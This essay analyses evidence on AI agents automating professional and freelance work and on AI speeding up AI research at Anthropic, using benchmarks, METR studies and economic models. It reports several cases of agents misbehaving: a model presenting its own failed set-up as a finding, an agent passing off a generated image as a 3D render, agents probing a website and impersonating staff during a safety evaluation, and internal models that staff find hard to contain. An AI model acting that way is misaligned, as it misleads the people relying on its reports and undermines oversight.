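The test belongs to a series that began with Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his work over to agents. They failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger round from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and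 Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

The researchers scored the results against a rubric of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%, and every result would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it.

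The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Their failures were typically errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style, but it produced a chart so crowded that readers would have missed the point. A human designer drew a simple chart instead.

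An agent that scores 65% may automate less than 65% of the job, because the items it misses may be the hard ones and a single serious fault can make the whole result unusable. The chances of meeting each item also multiply, as they do over the steps of a long task. If work must meet all ten items on a rubric, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each, then about 1% of its work is acceptable as it stands at 65% per item, 11% at 80%, and 60% at 95%. So an agent can improve for years without producing much that an employer could use unchanged, and then become useful quite suddenly. In practice an agent tends to meet or miss items together, so more of its work would pass than this calculation implies. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had an average score of 77.4% and passed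 45.9% of the tasks.

Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step. The headline result is less discouraging than it sounds, because if the researchers keep dropping tasks that agents have mastered, agents will continue to fail the test even as they take over more of the work. The number of tasks removed would then measure progress better than the score on the remaining tasks.

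Epoch AI is also just one small employer with high standards for its publications. A test of freelance work covers a much wider range of jobs and clients.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of projects that clients had already paid people to do. It has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

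An agent gets a client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with what a professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the agent's version to be at least as good. The table gives the rates from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which appeared by early July 2026.

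| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the benchmark's release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best result rose from 6 to 38 of 240 projects in about eight months. Some of the gain came from a better set-up. The last three agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent, playing a demanding client, criticised each draft until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The cost of running agents did not hold them back, because the limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, while freelancers had earned an average of $600 per project.

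The obstacle was the quality of the work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's version looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface detail.

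An automatic judge would have missed some of this. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge from an AI agent and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about four older models, but it rated newer models far too highly.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress. But to catch a fake picture, it would have had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shape, and agents are still poor at using such programs. If such a judge were used in training, it would give agents another loophole to exploit.

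On these projects, unlike in software, agents were no less likely to succeed when the work had taken the professional longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A longer time horizon in software therefore cannot be used to predict when an agent will be able to do a particular freelance job.

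### More code, but not as many products

Tests of agents working alone don't cover the more common case of a person using an agent. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The result surprised METR because the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

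METR reported new results in February 2026, using data from newer tools. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished about 18% sooner with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% sooner, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped them most. The 19% slowdown in the first trial is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' mistaken belief that they were faster is still a reason to distrust surveys.

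*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later had to reverse did not rise.

This is better evidence than a benchmark, since the changes went into a working product. But people whose employer counts their changes have a reason to split their work into smaller ones. Reversals also reveal only the worst mistakes. Code that works but is hard to maintain, the kind that METR's maintainers often rejected, would stay in place.

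Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so the additional work reached few additional users.

A simple calculation shows how such a large gain can shrink. Suppose writing code makes up a share c of the work behind a release, AI makes that part s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

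1 / (1 − c + c/s)

The 180% increase in coding activity and the 30% rise in output are consistent if coding became 2.8 times as fast and makes up about 36% of the work. On the same assumption, even instant coding would raise output by only 56%, because the rest of the time goes on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing it, and dealing with customers. The 36% is a rough figure because 180% is the top of the reported range and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding.

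### Why use lags behind ability

One explanation is that agents lack judgement and that current training cannot supply it. The failures at Epoch AI fit this explanation well. More coding practice may not teach a researcher to avoid mistaking a faulty set-up for a discovery. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but finds that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Labs will find it hard to write training tasks for weaknesses they cannot describe. In METR's November evaluations, models designed new AI tests that its staff did not find useful, which also fits this explanation.

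The speed of recent progress makes a lasting barrier less likely. The automation rate on freelance projects rose sixfold in eight months, from about 2.5%, on work that no program can score reliably. That rise would be surprising if agents could not learn what clients want. But many of these projects have a detailed brief and end in a single delivery, so they are a weak test of whether an agent can choose a research direction or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

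A more mundane explanation is that people cannot check agents' work fast enough. Suppose a developer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week reviewing colleagues' code. If agents double the number of changes, reviewing takes 20 hours. If they quadruple it, reviewing takes the whole week, leaving no time to decide what the agents should do next. The company could check less carefully, but the METR study suggests it would then accept a lot of bad code, at least from the agents of 2025.

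AI can take over some of the checking. The critic in the freelance test improved the results, and software tests already catch many faults. But the AI judge accepted more than twice as much work as people did, so a company that relied on one would have sent its clients a lot of substandard work. Review is a bottleneck largely because agents still make mistakes that only a person notices. As agents make fewer of these mistakes, people can check a sample of their work instead of all of it, as they do with trusted colleagues.

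The remaining explanation concerns employers more than agents. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David described how American factories gained little from electric motors for decades. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. Most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. A company that gives agents to its programmers but plans, approves and sells software as before may be making the same mistake.

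Slow adaptation would explain the difference between 180% and 30%, because most of the work behind a release lies outside coding. It cannot explain the results at Epoch AI or on the freelance projects, where agents worked alone, with no organisation to slow them down, and still did not do the work well enough. The evidence fits a mixture of causes, in which shortfalls in quality keep agents from working alone, while review and old habits limit what people gain from working with them. More capable models would help with quality and review. Old habits may take years to change even if the models improve quickly, though new companies can start without them.

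### Models that labs may not release

Customers can use only the agents that labs are willing to release. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found these stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

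OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company committed to withholding a particular model, and the views of unnamed employees do not show what management will decide. Released and tested models also cause problems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three incidents in October in which agents in an outside safety evaluation probed the group's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

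If labs held back their best models, the public would see a plateau even though technical progress had not stalled. Tests such as those of Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety would measure older, weaker agents, and outsiders could not measure the growing gap between public and internal models. The labs would also lose the revenue those models could have earned, just as the payments on their chips fall due.

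## Whether AI can speed up its own research past the limits

A lab can use a model internally without ever releasing it, and much of that use is AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The main argument against a stall is that, with this help, a lab can now put far more research effort into an obstacle than its human staff could supply, and research might remove many of the obstacles to better agents. Better methods get more out of scarce chips and training text, and continual learning may only require finding the right technique.

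The main reply is that AI research is experimental. Nobody can reliably predict which ideas will work, so researchers have to test them on chips, and agents without chips for experiments would produce mostly untested ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same reservation and predicts that the trend will lead to AI that designs its own successor only "given enough compute".

### Labour and experiments

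Economists would describe this with a production function, an equation that gives output in terms of inputs. Let S be the rate of software progress, L the research labour of people and AI together, and E experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version that comes from Ryan Greenblatt:

S = L^0.55 × E^0.45

Labour, experiment compute and the rate of progress all start at 1. Ten times the labour alone makes progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. If the lab also gets four times the experiment compute, progress is about 6.6 times as fast as at the start. Labour can partly replace compute here, because a lab that lost half its experiment compute could make up for it with 76% more labour.

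The opposite extreme is S = min(L, E), where the scarcer input sets the pace. If every idea needs one test run, ten times as many ideas with the same number of runs give no more results, and the extra labour adds nothing. A more general formula covers both cases and those in between:

S = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. Greenblatt's version has σ = 1, and the extreme case has σ = 0.

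| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10 times the labour, 4 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

σ makes a modest difference as long as experiment compute keeps growing. If compute is fixed, σ almost entirely determines how much AI labour can speed up research, and this is also when a lab would most need that labour to prevent a stall.

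### Whether labour can replace compute

In 2025 Parker Whitfill, whose model of time horizons left out AI labour, and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab should raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. Measuring compute in plain FLOP, they estimated σ at about 2.6, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. They then assumed that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the best current models. Those models keep growing, so each experiment costs more, and the number a lab can afford per researcher grows much more slowly than its FLOP per researcher. On that assumption, they estimated σ at roughly zero. The same data can therefore support either end of the table, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

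In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known AI training innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models. They could account for less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency, although an earlier estimate had put the total gain over those years at 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the Transformer. Its advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a researcher limited to small experiments might have seen little reason to prefer it.

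Barnett's 2025 study is more encouraging, and the OECD paper cites it as a reason not to expect a dramatic slowdown. It traced 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers could have made half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. But this count gives every innovation equal weight. If a few large innovations supply most of the gain, as Gundlach's results suggest, the half that needed little compute may account for much less than half the progress.

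Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses what this means for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. Davidson thinks the problem is real but slight. His *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Anyone who compares old and new methods at today's scale to measure progress will credit the method with the full factor of 4, although most of the gain came from larger training runs.

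Davidson guesses, however, that companies compare methods every few months, so scale changes little between comparisons. In the example, the method's advantage grows by about 8% each time compute doubles, so a company that measures progress at each doubling would overstate it only slightly. It is not publicly known whether companies measure progress this way.

### When progress would feed on itself

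Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, and the improved AI does the next round of research faster. The loop could in principle keep accelerating without new chips, but only if AI labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The equation for better methods in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model shows how the race works. In that equation the growth rate of A, the algorithmic multiplier, is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Replace E with the mix L^0.55 × E^0.45, hold compute fixed and suppose that AI does all the research. Suppose also that AI labour grows as A^k, where k says how much more research the same chips can do when software improves. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

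A^(0.55 × k × λ − β)

Progress speeds up if the exponent is positive, which requires 0.55 × k × λ/β to be greater than 1. If λ/β is 0.95, as estimated, k has to exceed 1.9. If doubling efficiency only lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, k is 1 and progress gradually slows. For progress to accelerate, each doubling has to raise useful labour almost fourfold, so the AI researchers must get better as well as more numerous. This threshold is rough because the 0.95 estimate comes from a model in which compute is the only input.

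Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. Greater capability lets AI take over more kinds of research task, and greater efficiency lets it do more of the tasks it has already taken over. With fixed compute and human labour, a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve quickly. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is improving at close to the required rate and could be just above or below it. The acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations. How fast efficiency improves alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

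Training time sets a further limit. If each new model takes three months to train, a lab can train at most four in succession in a year, however fast its researchers work. Shorter runs would allow more models per year, but each run would use less compute on the same chips, which would offset some of the gain.

Even if the feedback loop weakens, AI labour could still greatly speed up progress for several years. Progress would stall only if compute or ideas ran short while that effect was fading.

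### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

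The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

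The figure depends a lot on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The best score on the public index has also risen about 1.4 times as fast as the index's trend predicted.

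Unreleased models make the acceleration clearer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could attribute the whole change to one jump, the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview. The models released internally since then rule that out and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The result surprised even some close observers, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

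*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A year is a short horizon here, because the leading labs may be able to keep growing faster than the world's chip supply until 2027 or 2028. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

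The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement in which the company was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Those gains fall within the period METR measured. METR accepts that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so AI's share may have grown since. If it has, the case for a large AI share rests on only a few months of progress.

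A faster rise in the index is not enough to identify its cause. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in its public index in 2024, and that one did not require AI systems to do the research.

Readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep confidential information from other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job at Anthropic and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

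Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

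### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks a doubling means much more than it seems to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she works backwards from overall progress to research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute is A × C, and C is growing no faster than before, so better methods have to supply all the extra growth. If overall progress speeds up by a factor s, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

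s + (s − 1) × g_C/g_A

where g_C and g_A are the earlier growth rates of training compute and of A. For s = 2 the result is 3 if the two used to grow equally fast, and 2.5 if A grew twice as fast as C. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Labour is only one input to better methods, and if experiment compute matters equally and is not growing faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. It is as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside, an effect the company could probably not have achieved by hiring any number of people.

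This estimate depends heavily on the speed-up it starts from. The table repeats the calculation with Greenblatt's weights and equal earlier growth in A and C, leaving out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder. In the lower two rows, 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI. The last column shows the case where research compute has risen as far above its old trend as labour has.

| Speed-up due to AI | Methods must improve faster by | Labour needed, compute on trend | Labour needed, compute raised equally |
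|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (METR's round figure) | 3.0 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 1.7 (from the estimate of 1.9) | 2.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.3 (from the estimate of 1.4) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to ten. But such reports are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of this kind and criticised its small sample, coarse answers and framing. It also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such effects. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent on it.

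Cotra's larger claim is that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This depends on how much progress each doubling of the pace requires. Suppose the pace of progress doubled over the past 12 months, and each further doubling requires the same amount of progress as the last. At twice the pace, the next doubling would take six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many would fit into a year.

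Something would break long before then, but it matters more whether each doubling requires the same amount of progress. If each requires twice as much as the one before, the pace keeps doubling once a year, which is very fast but not an explosion. If each requires three times as much, the doublings take 18 months, then 27, and the acceleration fades. One year of data, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the estimate, is not enough to distinguish these cases.

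### How much of the credit belongs to chips

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute stayed on its old trend, and Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more. In Greenblatt's model, with a constant price for extra compute, it pays to keep buying until research compute has also risen by a factor of K. Progress then speeds up by

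K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

In a threefold productivity gain, labour contributes a factor of 1.8 and compute a factor of 1.6. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI itself and 36% to the extra research compute that AI made worth buying. The remaining 20% is due to neither.

METR's finding doesn't contradict this, because it concerns training compute rather than research compute. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is much less secure than it looks, because a chip shortage would remove compute's contribution and leave only the smaller gain from labour.

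However, the claim that AI accounts for less than half is fragile because it assumes the price of extra compute stays the same as the company buys more. In the same model, AI's share passes 50% once each doubling of research compute makes the next chip about 15% more expensive. Anthropic's extra compute was probably expensive, since chip rents were rising and the company was renting at short notice.

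Total spending also offers little evidence of a surge in research compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has roughly quadrupled every year, and steady growth cannot explain a change of pace. For research compute to surge, research would have had to take a rising share of the chips just as customers needed many more of them. Anthropic has not published the split over time, so this is possible, but it would have meant turning away paying users. Extra compute probably explains some of the change, though less than Tadepalli's model implies.

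### Work that faster coding does not touch

Code output is another way to estimate how much faster researchers have become. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That does not mean they did eight times as much research, because researchers also choose problems, design experiments, interpret results and explain them to each other.

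Suppose researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and their output follows a formula like Greenblatt's with equal weights. If AI raises useful code eightfold and leaves the other work unchanged, a researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, software progress then speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Overall progress speeds up by less because training compute grows no faster than before. The overall speedup is 1.4 times if A and C used to grow at the same rate.

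This is close to the lower of METR's figures, and a labour gain of 2.8 is far below Cotra's ten. The estimate could be too low, because AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis. But there are good reasons to think it is too high. Agents often use more lines than a person would for the same function, and people ask them for tools and charts they would not have bothered to write by hand. If half of the increase is this kind of extra code, useful code has risen only fourfold, and the researcher's output has doubled.

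The half of a researcher's job that isn't coding matters more as coding gets faster. If none of that half could be replaced, even instant coding would at most double a researcher's output. This limit seems too pessimistic for today's research, since people who could already write all the code they needed would hardly have gone on to produce eight times as much code. But it may become more accurate, because agents still did badly at work that depends on judgement in both METR's and Epoch AI's autumn tests. An agent that writes code a hundred times as fast but still picks the wrong experiment wastes compute, which is scarcer than code.

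### What would decide between these views

Experiments inside a lab could settle much of this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

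This is much better evidence than a survey because people were randomly assigned a model and METR measured the result. It compares two agents, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with none. The task is also easy to score, and counting hours of a person's time doesn't measure the chips used.

A version that also varied the compute could measure σ directly. Some participants would get four times as much experiment compute as others, and half of each group would use the stronger agent. Suppose the stronger agent doubles participants' effective labour. If σ is 1, it speeds up progress by 46% at either level of compute. If σ is 0.5, the speedup is 38% at the lower level and 71% at the higher one. If σ is 2, the agent helps more at the lower level. The task would have to be a real research problem, with experiments large enough to reveal methods that only help at scale.

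Labs already have much of the other data. They could publish how their research compute has grown, which would test Tadepalli's argument. They could also publish how much compute new methods save at a fixed scale, which would show how much progress depends on ever larger runs. Anthropic has proposed that labs report how they divide their compute. It also called off METR's planned check of how Anthropic split compute between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion.

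If those figures stay private, a slowdown in compute growth may provide the test. If the leading labs' compute growth fell sharply in 2027 or 2028 and software progress kept its pace for a year or more, that would be strong evidence that AI labour can replace experiments. If software progress slowed about as much as compute growth, even with better agents than ever doing the research, chips would be the limit.
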